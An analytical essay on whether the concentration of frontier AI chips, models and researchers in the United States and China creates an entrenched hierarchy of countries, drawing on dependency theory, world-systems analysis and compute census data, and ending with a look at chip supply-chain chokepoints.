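# Does the concentration of frontier AI development entrench a global hierarchy of countries?

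## The question and the theories used to answer it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models, and nearly all belong to companies based in the United States or China. Most other countries use the models but cannot make them. Many scholars and officials think this arrangement creates a lasting hierarchy, with the few countries that produce frontier AI at the top and the rest dependent on them. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) quotes a French government commission that warned in 2024 of a "one-way dependence on other countries". A further question is whether the developers are gaining power at the expense of governments or working with the governments of their home countries, in which case the power is American or Chinese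 as much as it is corporate.

The claim about ranks combines concentration, hierarchy and entrenchment, which do not always occur together. Concentration means that there are few producers. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all suppliers. A single supplier gives an index of 10,000, and four equal suppliers give 2,500. Hierarchy means unequal power between countries, so that one can harm another in ways the other cannot return. Canada makes most of the world's maple syrup, but this extreme concentration gives it no power over other countries because they do not need maple syrup. Entrenchment means that a ranking lasts because the lower-ranked countries cannot replace what they lack and gain little capacity from taking part. Even a steep hierarchy can fail to last. Britain was at the centre of the world economy in the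 nineteenth century, but the United States had replaced it by 1950.

A chart of who owns the world's AI chips shows only that ownership is concentrated. The claim that this creates a hierarchy of countries also requires evidence that other countries need the chips and cannot get them elsewhere. The claim that the hierarchy is entrenched requires evidence that this will still be true a generation from now.

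AI production also has layers, and a country can be strong in one and absent from the next. Miners and refiners supply copper, silicon, gallium and other minerals. American companies lead in designing the processors. A single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML, that print circuits onto silicon with light. Data centres house tens of thousands of chips and need large amounts of electricity and cooling water. The computing power they provide is called compute. Developers use it to train models, by adjusting billions of internal numbers called parameters until a model performs well, and then to run the models for users. Applications such as coding assistants and diagnostic tools are built on these models. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) argues that political influence now comes from producing AI rather than using it,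 so a country with plenty of smartphones and good engineers may still have no say in how AI works or on what terms its citizens may use it.

### Dependency

The oldest theory that writers now apply to AI began as an argument about commodity prices. The Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch made it for the United Nations in *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems* (1950), and Hans Singer, an economist on the UN's staff, made it in the same month in *The Distribution of Gains between Investing and Borrowing Countries* (reprinted 1975). *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis* (Toye and Toye 2003) defines the thesis as the claim that the terms of trade between raw materials and manufactures have moved against raw materials over the long run.

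A country's terms of trade are its export prices divided by its import prices, times 100. If export prices stay at 100 while import prices rise from 100 to 125, the terms of trade fall from 100 to 80 (100 ÷ 125 × 100). The country must then export a quarter more goods to pay for the same imports. Singer argued that such changes deeply affect the national incomes of poor countries, though economists commonly thought trade mattered less to poor countries than to industrial ones.

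Prebisch disputed the doctrine that countries exporting raw materials have no need to industrialise. According to that doctrine, competition lowers the price of manufactures as industry becomes more productive, so a country that grows coffee gets more machines for each sack without building a factory. Prebisch accepted the reasoning but found that prices had moved the other way. The ratio of raw-material prices to manufactured prices fell from an index value of 100 in 1876–80 to 64.1 in 1936–38. Productivity had grown faster in industry than in farming and mining, so under the doctrine the ratio should have risen.

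The same text uses an invented example to show how gains in productivity could be divided. In it, output per worker rises from 100 to 120 in primary production (farming and mining) and from 100 to 160 in industry, and the two contribute equally to finished goods. If money incomes stay the same and prices fall with costs, each side can buy 140 units of finished goods, up from 100. If incomes instead rise to 120 in primary production, matching productivity, and to 180 in industry, exceeding it, primary producers can buy 112 units and industrial producers 168. The total is 280 units in both cases.

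Prebisch argued that incomes behave differently in industrial countries (which he called the centre) and raw-material countries (the periphery) because of how wages move over the business cycle. In a boom, employers in the centre compete for workers and unions press their demands, so part of the profits goes to higher wages. Those wages are hard to cut in the slump that follows, so the pressure to lower costs passes to the periphery, where workers have weaker organisations and incomes fall more easily. Raw-material prices rise faster than industrial prices in each boom but fall further in each slump, and the gap widens over many cycles.

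Prebisch's evidence is weaker than his account of the mechanism. He relied on British import and export price indexes and himself regretted that they ignored improvements in quality, so that a lamp made in 1938 counts as no better than one made in 1876. The series also does not show the steady decline he described. It fell from 85.8 just before the First World War to 67.3 in 1921–25, and was 68.7 in 1946–47. About half of the whole fall came across the war years, which looks more like a single shock than a trend.

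In the case of AI, the argument applies to a country that sells minerals, crops or data-labelling work and buys AI services from abroad. If Prebisch's mechanism holds, the gains from better AI will go to developers' profits and salaries, and the country's terms of trade will worsen or at best stay the same. This requires developers to be able to keep prices up. Timcke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, draws on the dependency tradition but gives two reasons to doubt that they can: developers undercut one another, and freely available models limit what anyone can charge. In that case AI would get cheaper for importers, much as in the textbook account. The price argument is probably the part of dependency theory that fits AI least well. Later versions of the theory are based on control and don't depend on the price argument.

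By the 1960s several Latin American countries had built the factories that Prebisch recommended but had not become independent. Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a Brazilian sociologist who much later became the country's president, and Enzo Faletto, a Chilean sociologist, wanted to know why. *Dependency and development in Latin America* (Cardoso and Faletto, 1979) separates how varied an economy is from who makes the decisions in it, two matters that economists tended to treat as one. Growth and autonomy need not come together. Argentina and Brazil had begun to make capital goods, the machines that other industries use for production, yet foreigners controlled their industrial sectors. China, Egypt and Cuba had won some freedom of decision but remained far behind the rich countries in production and income.

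Cardoso's essay *Dependency and Development in Latin America* reports that manufacturing's share of American direct investment in the region rose from 7 per cent in 1929 to 34 per cent in 1968, and in Mexico from 1 per cent to 68. Companies such as Volkswagen and General Electric were now selling to local customers, so they had reason to want some of those customers to prosper. Cardoso concluded that dependency and development "are not contradictory terms". But the technology and the industries that make the machines stayed abroad, so each round of growth made the country rely on foreign suppliers again, which sustained foreign control.

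Cardoso and Faletto also argued that foreign control lasts partly because some groups within the dependent country gain from it and defend it, although others resist. In AI, the groups that gain could include a telecoms company that resells an American cloud service, or start-ups whose products run on a foreign model. Their argument implies that countries will get data centres, jobs and useful applications from AI, while decisions about chips, training and access will still be made elsewhere. Strong growth would be consistent with this forecast, so testing it requires evidence about who makes those decisions.

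The American sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein gave the theory its best-known form, which links concentration to hierarchy more directly than any other theory discussed here. He was one of several writers outside Latin America who adopted Prebisch's terms and changed them considerably, as Joseph Love notes in *Raul Prebisch and the Origins of the Doctrine of Unequal Exchange*. Wallerstein describes a single capitalist world economy with a core, a periphery and a semi-periphery between them. His book *World-Systems Analysis* explains that an activity belongs to the core when it is a monopoly or close to one. Profits are higher in these activities because they have few sellers, so when their products are traded for those of more competitive activities, profit flows to the countries where the near-monopolies are. The ranks strictly apply to production processes, and "core country" is shorthand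 for a country that has many of the profitable ones.

The products that put a country in the core can change over time. Wallerstein (1974), in *Dependence in an Interdependent World*, points out that in the sixteenth century Poland sold wheat to Holland and bought textiles. By the middle of the twentieth century, poor countries often made textiles, and rich countries exported wheat as well as electronics. So hosting a data centre, or even training a model, puts a country in the core only while few others can do it.

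In his account, the semi-periphery serves the system in two ways. It is a political buffer, because people in the middle tend to compare themselves with those below. It also takes in capital that leaves older industries in the core when wages there have risen too far. Semi-peripheral governments intervene in markets more than others do, because the market alone will not move their countries up the hierarchy, and they often try to reserve the home market for domestic producers. National programmes for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country claims to control at one or more levels, fit this description fairly well.

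Wallerstein accepted that countries move between ranks, but he denied that all can rise together and held that those who rise do so at the expense of others who decline. This is partly true by definition, because if ranks are positions in an order, a country can move up only if another moves down. The claim that countries gain income or skill at the expense of others is much stronger, and it does not follow from that definition.

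Critics have complained that many propositions of this kind cannot be disproved. *World-Systems Analysis* replies that the dispute is over which approach explains long-run change more plausibly, but this does not establish what evidence would count against the theory. The sociologist Theda Skocpol and the political scientist Aristide Zolberg objected instead that governments have motives that do not come from the market. This seems right for AI, where a government may block sales its firms would like to make because it fears a rival's military strength.

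### The division of labour

Folker Fröbel, Jürgen Heinrichs and Otto Kreye, three West German researchers, studied the same inequality by looking at where firms put their factories. Their book *The New International Division of Labour* (1977 in German, 1980 in English) followed West German textile and clothing firms that were cutting jobs at home and opening plants in low-wage countries. In the older division of labour, poor countries sold raw materials and bought manufactured goods. In the new one, firms move manufacturing to those countries, one production step at a time. The book gives three conditions for this: a very large supply of cheap labour, techniques that break production into steps a worker can learn quickly, and transport and communications good enough to run a plant from another continent.

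The typical result was an export zone. The firm imported cloth or components, local workers performed one operation on them, and the firm exported the product. Employment grew, but skills grew little, if at all, because the workers learned only one part of a process designed at headquarters and the plant bought little from nearby businesses.

In AI, this means that low-wage countries label training data and assemble servers, while research, design and ownership stay where they are. Timcke describes this pattern, with assembly done in places such as Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines while the profit margins go to companies that hold the intellectual property. He calls it unequal exchange, the economist Arghiri Emmanuel's term for an hour's work in a poor country trading for much less than an hour's work in a rich one, even when the workers are equally productive. Timcke mostly asserts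 the equal productivity rather than showing it. Low pay alone is also consistent with the ordinary view that work many people can do pays badly. Distinguishing the two views would require evidence on what happens next, in particular whether workers and local firms move on to harder tasks.

### Bargaining between firms and states

Dependency writers tend to treat the multinational company as an arm of the core. Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, treated it as one party to a negotiation with the host state, the foreign country where it means to invest. In his theory of the obsolescing bargain, set out in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a mining company is in the stronger position before it invests, because it has the capital and the know-how and can go elsewhere. The host state therefore offers low taxes and long concessions. Once the mine is working, the risk has gone, the equipment cannot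 be moved, and local engineers have learned how to run it, so the government renegotiates the terms. The oil nationalisations of the 1970s made the theory famous.

Like a mine, a data centre can't be moved. But most of its value depends on technology that the host country must keep importing. Chips become outdated within a few years, and the host must buy new ones from the same few suppliers. Users reach the model over a network, and a developer that runs it on its own servers can alter it or switch it off. A government that seized the building would be left with ageing processors. Vernon's mechanism should therefore work for land, power lines and buildings, but fail wherever the host needs a steady supply of new technology.

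In *Rival States, Rival Firms* (1991), the business scholar John Stopford and the political economist Susan Strange argued that studying only the bargain between one firm and one government leaves too much out. Drawing on Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia, they described a three-sided diplomacy in which governments deal with other governments, governments deal with firms, and firms deal with each other. They argued that states need companies because they compete more for shares of world production than for territory. Today, a government that wants a large AI data centre may have to reach terms with a developer, a chip designer and the US government, which can refuse the export licence. The developer and the chip designer also have contracts with each other.

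The literature is divided on whether states or firms lead in these dealings. Strange later wrote that markets had become the masters of governments on many crucial issues. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, sets this beside newer work showing that states use corporate networks to strengthen themselves, and concludes that governments have more reason to rely on powerful AI companies than to restrain them. The newer work is hard to reconcile with the view that states are losing authority to firms. Srivastava and Bullock expect both cooperation and conflict, with governments trying to control AI companies while also governing through them. Their account is plausible but rules out very little. Finding out which side gives way requires a case in which a developer and its home state want different things.

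Countries may also be the wrong unit of analysis. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020), an early attempt to apply dependency ideas to AI, suggests that technology corporations can themselves be centres of power, with consumers and civil society on the periphery. On that view, a user in Ohio may have no more influence over a developer than a user in Nairobi. But the user in Ohio votes for the government that regulates the developer. The paper also warns against pairs such as "North and South", which hide much of the variety on both sides.

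### Coercion through trade and networks

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) distinguishes two ways a country gains power from trade. In the supply effect, trade brings in goods that make the country stronger. In the influence effect, the ability to stop the trade gives it power over its partner. This influence depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and how hard it would be for the partner to buy or sell elsewhere. In the late 1930s Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for around one per cent of Germany's trade, so ending the trade would have ruined Bulgaria's economy and hardly affected Germany's. Germany had this influence without a monopoly, because Bulgaria could not easily reach the other buyers for its tobacco. Hierarchy can therefore exist without much concentration.

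While Hirschman looked at pairs of countries, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman looked at networks in a 2019 article on what they call weaponized interdependence. They observe that global business runs through a small number of hubs, such as the SWIFT system, which banks use to send one another payment messages. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Ereli calls compute almost a textbook case of both.

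The chokepoint and panopticon effects vary by layer. Chips give a strong chokepoint but a weak panopticon, because a government can forbid a sale but ordinarily can't see what a chip already installed abroad is computing. A model that runs on the developer's own servers gives both, since every query passes through those servers and the developer can close an account within the day. An open-weight model, whose parameters anybody may download, gives neither once downloaded.

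Ereli sorts countries into three tiers: the United States and China, then states that are building capacity but don't make the essential parts themselves, then everyone else. He concedes that a ranking of who is ahead at one moment would be only a curiosity, and bases his case for a real hierarchy on the tools that maintain it, which are export controls, the bundling of chip sales with diplomatic favours, and the scarcity of power and water. These tools support a hierarchy, but it is less clear whether they entrench it, because a country that loses access has a motive to find substitutes. By Ereli's own account, China responded to American chip controls by developing its own processors, factories and models, though it still trails at the leading edge. Few other countries could do the same, which is perhaps a better argument that the hierarchy is entrenched for them.

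### The objection from South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan are the standard cases cited against dependency theory. Both were poor in the 1950s and relied on American aid, foreign markets and foreign technology. An introduction to Wallerstein's *Three Paths Upward Mobility within Capitalist World Economy* notes that both developed substantially up to the 1980s while keeping many features of dependency, which the theory had seemed to rule out. In 1966 Taiwan opened an export zone at Kaohsiung for the kind of simple assembly work that Fröbel, Heinrichs and Kreye thought held little promise. Taiwanese factories now make the chips that frontier AI runs on.

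South Korea's development counts against some dependency writers more than others. Gabriel Palma's survey, *Dependency*, describes a school in which some held that development was impossible within world capitalism, some drew practical development strategies from the theory, and some denied that it was a formal theory at all. South Korea refutes the first position. Cardoso never held it, and in *Consumption of Dependency Theory in the United States* he complained that critical work continuing earlier Latin American studies had been turned abroad into a product in various versions. He expected dependent countries to industrialise, but his account does not obviously predict Samsung and TSMC, since advanced technology was supposed to stay in the centre.

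Wallerstein replied that countries can rise by one of three routes: seizing a chance while the world economy contracts, accepting an invitation from the core, or relying on themselves. On this account, the United States invited South Korea and Taiwan up during the Cold War with aid, military protection and an open market. This explains a good deal, but the Philippines also had American aid and American bases and did not rise in the same way. That suggests that land reform and the steering of credit towards exporters, both policies of the governments in Seoul and Taipei, mattered too. The reply also weakens the theory, which then allows for both countries that rise and countries that stay poor but gives little help in predicting which will do which.

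It is uncertain how far the precedent applies to AI. South Korea and Taiwan caught up in industries where a latecomer could license the technology and buy the machines. Timcke asks whether the cost of AI infrastructure and the security controls around it now make it impossible to catch up this way. South Korea and Taiwan also took some thirty years, and frontier AI in its present form is much younger than that. No one has yet seen a ranking in AI last a generation, so researchers can only judge entrenchment from signs of whether the gaps are closing.

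### Four questions for the cases

The theories disagree about causes, but they point to things that one can check, country by country.

1. Can a supplier, or the supplier's government, withdraw access? Hirschman and Farrell and Newman make this the test of power. It needs a separate answer for chips, for data centres and for models.
2. Can the country replace what it would lose, how soon, and at what cost in quality? If it can do so cheaply, the threat of withdrawal is worth little, however concentrated the industry may be.
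3. Who gains the income and the skill? Cardoso and Faletto expected growth under foreign control, and Fröbel, Heinrichs and Kreye expected jobs that teach little. Wages, ownership and the careers of workers and local firms would show whether either was right.
4. Do countries change rank? A single clear rise would count against the claim that the order is fixed, and if nobody moves over a long period, that would count for it. Wallerstein would add that one should look for who went down.

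## Where AI computing power, models and researchers are

No public register lists the world's AI chips, and cloud companies treat the number they keep in each place as highly confidential. Researchers have therefore had to estimate where the chips are from indirect evidence, such as the options on a company's website, customs records, sales figures and press releases. These methods measure different things, which explains much of the disagreement about how concentrated AI is.

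### The Oxford census

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, made the first attempt to map AI computing power worldwide. They studied the public cloud, which is computing power that companies rent to any customer over the internet. They covered three American providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). Customers of these companies must choose a "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres near a named city, and can see which chips it offers. In October 2023 the researchers checked every region for Nvidia's main AI processors, chiefly the V100 (launched in 2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2023).

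They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States 22. The two countries differed much more in chip quality. Eight American regions offered the H100, and the only other region that did was in the Netherlands. Eighteen American regions and nine Chinese regions offered the A100.

The researchers then sorted countries into three groups. The "Compute North" was the United States, China and 15 other countries with A100s or H100s, which are good enough for training models. The 13 countries of the "Compute South" had only V100s, which are better suited to running finished models. All other countries were in the "Compute Desert", with no AI chips in the public cloud. The grouping had a legal purpose, because a government can enforce its rules most easily on machines in its own territory. A country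 in the Compute North could require an audit before anyone trains a model there. A country in the Compute South could do little more than control which finished models run on local machines, and one in the Compute Desert could not do even that.

These groups show where six companies had put Nvidia chips in 2023, but they are too crude to rank countries. A region with a handful of chips counts the same as one with many thousands, which is how China comes out ahead of the United States. The ten experts the researchers interviewed generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given type, so a count of chips would probably have shown a wider gap. The census also left out Google's own TPU processors and company and government clusters outside the public cloud. Finland therefore falls in the Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 processors.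 Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, is in the Compute South.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues considered why the newest chips were in America. US export controls explain why China had no H100s, but not why most other countries had none. One possible explanation is that new chips reach American data centres first and spread later, in which case the gap should shrink. The other is path dependence. The first large group of developers was in the United States, so cloud companies put their training machines there. Developers elsewhere could send their work to those machines with little loss of speed, so providers had little reason to build more in other countries. If this is right, the concentration could last.

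The Oxford group repeated the census at the end of 2024, adding three European providers. The group found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The added providers make it hard to tell whether AI chips had spread since the first census. Brazil was the only South American country still counted as a host. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had one region with V100s in the first census, and chips that old may no longer have qualified.

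Counts of data centres are an even less reliable measure of AI computing power. La Nación's *Estos son los países que más albergan centros de datos* reports figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. Hardly anyone believes that Germany has more AI computing power than China, and the AI Index warns that one very large centre can provide more computing power than many small ones.

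### Counting chips

Epoch AI, a research group, measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of simple operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't reflect differences in memory or software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

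Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimates, published in October 2026, are based on customs records and data on domestic production. According to an investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, the American share of new computing power was roughly 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 per cent of the chips but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, because its chips were weaker.

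This trend is evidence against the idea that other countries would catch up with the United States after a delay. If chips were spreading outwards from the United States, its share of new supply should have fallen by now, but it has risen. As long as that share stays above 72 per cent, the American share of the total will keep growing. Other countries are still adding chips, but Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of the leading machines had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, so a country that only doubles its capacity each year may well lose ground.

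Pilz and colleagues had found similar shares with a different method. They compiled a list of 500 AI supercomputers from company announcements and other public sources, and found that 75 per cent of their computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China in early 2025. The list covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. The American share is more credible because the two methods agree on it and are unlikely to have the same errors, but the Chinese share is less certain under both. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because they include only systems that could be verified. Customs data have gaps too. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a mismatch that Epoch AI thinks is consistent with smuggling.

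Countries differ even more in their largest sites than in their national totals. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe together appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana.

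### Location, ownership and operation

Suppose Amazon owns and runs a data centre in Ireland and rents it to a French start-up. The Irish government has some power over the chips because of where they are, the American government because of who owns and runs them, and the French government because of who uses them. A table of national shares can count the chips under only one of these countries.

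Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, and their share had been falling.

China has about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power by location but only 5 per cent by ownership, partly because the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. The world total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so 5 per cent is about a million. Epoch AI estimates separately that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million into China by then, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median raises China's share to a little over 8 per cent. Differences in dates and methods could account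 for the rest of the gap.

Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these made up about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026, and a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models. An earlier ChinaTalk article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated the total, including rented chips, at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate, based on what Chinese models would need for training and use, came to nearly the same number, but ChinaTalk was confident of the result only to within a factor of ten.

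Ownership also differs from use among American companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, and the figures count it as belonging to those companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the leading American developers together probably used less than half. The two best-known developers therefore depend on other companies for their most important input. This complicates the argument that frontier developers are gathering power for themselves, because so much of the hardware belongs to their suppliers, although Google is both supplier and developer.

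Who operates a data centre matters because the operator can inspect or cut off a customer, and its home government may be able to order it to do so. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024, and uses investment as a rough measure of capacity. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the total investment. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the American share of investment was 56 per cent. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5 per cent of the total investment. The researchers could not identify an operator for another 36 per cent, so the American share may well be higher.

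The United States claims authority over its companies wherever they operate. Under the Cloud Act of 2018, for example, American law enforcement agencies can use warrants to demand data that US companies hold abroad. A country that attracts an American data centre gains authority over the building and the machines, but the United States keeps authority over the company that runs them, and with it what Farrell and Newman call a chokepoint.

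### Where the 90 per cent figure comes from

Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, write that the United States and China "command 90 percent of global computing power". GZERO Media repeated the figure in 2026, alongside results from the second Oxford census. In a 2025 New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald, Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur had made a narrower version of the claim, that American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, "according to the Oxford data and other research".

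In the second census, American companies operated 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. American and Chinese companies together operated 126, or 95 per cent. This is a share of the number of regions, whatever their size. The census also covers only nine large providers, all of them American, Chinese or European, so it leaves out Japanese and Indian cloud companies. Only 48 of the 132 regions, or 36 per cent, were located in the United States and China, because American companies ran 63 of theirs abroad.

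The 90 per cent figure may also have a second source. Pilz and colleagues' shares for the United States (75 per cent) and China (15 per cent) add up to 90. These shares do measure computing power, but by location and from a partial list. Writers who say that two countries "control" 90 per cent may have either calculation in mind, or a mixture of the two.

| What is measured | United States | China | Date |
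|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips, by location (ITPro) | 20% | 17% | End of 2024 |
| The same regions, by nationality of operator (NZ Herald) | 66% | 30% | End of 2024 |
| Power of listed AI supercomputers, by location (Pilz and colleagues) | 75% | 15% | Early 2025 |
| Power of AI chips, by owner (Epoch AI) | 71% (five firms) | Just over 5% | End of 2025 |
| Power of AI chips supplied since 2022, by location (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% | October 2026 |

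In Epoch's location data, the United States and China together have about 82 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so the figure of 90 per cent is somewhat high but not absurd. The bigger problem is that the combined figure suggests two roughly equal powers, when the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. China's total is closer to that of all other countries combined than to that of the United States.

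### Models

Models look far less concentrated by developer than chipmaking and minerals, which are further up the supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for frontier models in Epoch's database and found that it was about 490 by developer in 2025, equivalent to a market of 20 equal-sized developers. When Akimitsu grouped the developers by nationality, the index was much higher, at 2,977 in 2023 and 5,539 in 2026.

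Both results come from the same models, but the index squares the shares, which makes it very sensitive to how they are grouped. Ten American developers with 4 per cent each contribute 160 points if they count separately (10 × 4²), but 1,600 if they count as one country (40²). The right grouping depends on the question. Competition among ten American developers benefits a business looking for a cheap supplier, but it may not help a government worried about being cut off, because one order from Washington could bind all ten.

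In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models (48.2 per cent) and American organisations released 68 (41.5 per cent). The national index adds up the squares of each country's percentage share. China contributes about 2,320 points and the United States about 1,719, for a total of roughly 4,040. The other 17 models add almost nothing if they come from many countries and 107 points if they all come from one, so the index must lie between about 4,040 and 4,150. National concentration therefore rose between 2023 and 2025.

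The 2026 value of 5,539 is much weaker evidence because it is based on 23 models released by July, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. If two countries had each released half the models, the index would be exactly 5,000, so 5,539 means that one country released well over half. The value is consistent with three countries releasing 16, 6 and 1 models. If the second country had made two of those 16 models, the index would have been about 4,930.

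The index also combines how evenly the United States and China share the lead with how much is left for everyone else. If China catches up with the United States, the index falls, even though a country such as Brazil is no better off. For Brazil, the more useful number is the share of models from outside the two leaders, which was 17 out of 164, or about 10 per cent.

A simple count also treats a small model that few people use the same as the best in the world, so the choice of which models to include can reverse the ranking. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives a shorter list of notable models for 2024: 40 American, 15 Chinese and three European. The United States is far ahead on that list, and the index is about 5,450. A chart by Dror Poleg, also based on Epoch's data, weights each model by the computing power used to train it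 and shows the United States and China with nearly all of the total. That is probably closer to what people mean by the frontier, though it undercounts good models trained with little computing power. When models are counted by use, Chinese models do very well on at least one platform.

### Researchers

Researchers can move more easily than data centres, and their distribution has been changing in a different direction. Winter-Levy and Leicht say that the United States and China employ 70 per cent of the world's top machine-learning researchers. The best-known data trace the careers of researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and end in 2022. TIME reports that China produces far more of these researchers than the United States does, and according to CFR it produces close to half of those in the top tier. Many of them go on to work in America, but the share working in China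 more than doubled between 2019 and 2022.

While chips were becoming more concentrated in the United States, researchers were becoming less so, mainly to China's benefit. A Stanford analysis cited by TIME found that more than half of the researchers behind the breakthrough of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had never left China to study or work. The United States has since introduced a $100,000 fee on visas for skilled foreign workers, which may speed up the shift, but the conference data are too old to show whether it has. The data also leave out people whose employers don't let them publish, who could be a large part of a frontier developer's staff.

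In smaller countries, a shortage of chips can itself drive researchers away. Nicolás Wolovick, a computer science professor at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, runs one of his country's most advanced AI computing centres in a converted room with ageing chips. He told the New York Times that his best students regularly leave for the United States or Europe, where they can get the processors they need. One professor's experience cannot show how common this is. If it is common, researchers move to where the chips are, and a country that bought chips later would have fewer engineers able to use them.

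## Countries that control parts of the chip supply chain

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea do not build frontier models, but at present nobody can make a leading AI chip without them. If they can turn this into influence, they and the countries that build frontier models depend on each other, and the hierarchy is less steep than a count of chips or models suggests. China is strong in other parts of the supply chain and has used that strength more openly than the others, though it also has its own frontier developers.

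### From mineral to accelerator

An AI accelerator, the processor that does most of the computing in an AI data centre, is made of silicon, which comes from quartz. Smelters turn the quartz into silicon metal, 87 per cent of it in China, and other firms purify the silicon and slice it into wafers. The lasers and power converters around the processor often use gallium, and China produces nearly all the world's raw gallium. Many of the machines that make chips contain magnets made of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and China processes most of the world's supply.

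A company, usually Nvidia, designs the chip. A factory then prints the finest layers onto the wafer with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only ASML makes. Factories in Taiwan do most of this leading-edge work. They etch the wafers and clean their equipment with fluorine-based gases, and Powell argues in *Ever heard of Fluorspar?* that China's control over these gases is a neglected chokepoint. High-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked vertically, sits next to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply it. TSMC joins the memory and processor in a final step called advanced packaging.

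Akimitsu measured most of these steps on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, with cloud computing for comparison:

| Step | Leading supplier | Share | Index | Shares counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | China | 99% | 9,804 | Country |
| Rare-earth processing | China | 90% | 8,100 | Country |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | 10,000 | Company |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan | 92% | No figure | Country |
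| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | 57% | 4,174 | Company |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 | Company |
| Cloud computing | Three American companies | 63% | 1,410 | Company |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steeply towards the physical inputs. Part of this rise comes from a change of units, because the index counts minerals by country but cloud computing by company. The three American cloud companies have a combined share of 63 per cent, so counting them as one country gives an index of at least 3,969 (63²). For memory, company shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent give an index of 4,174, and combining the two South Korean companies raises it to about 6,600. After this correction, the steps stay in the same order, but concentration rises less steeply.

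Owning mineral reserves gives a country little power. Brazil has a quarter of the world's rare-earth reserves but produces almost no rare earths. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines 73 per cent of the world's cobalt, a battery metal, but China refines 79 per cent of it despite having only 1.3 per cent of the reserves. Akimitsu found that, for every mineral with reported reserves, refining was the most concentrated stage of the supply chain and reserves were the least concentrated.

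Other countries could in principle build refineries. Gallium is the easiest case, because it is a by-product of aluminium ore and needs no mine of its own. Western refiners process about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product between ore and metal, yet recover almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. A new producer runs the same risk, because an established one can cut prices until the newcomer fails. Akimitsu therefore recommends that governments guarantee a minimum price.

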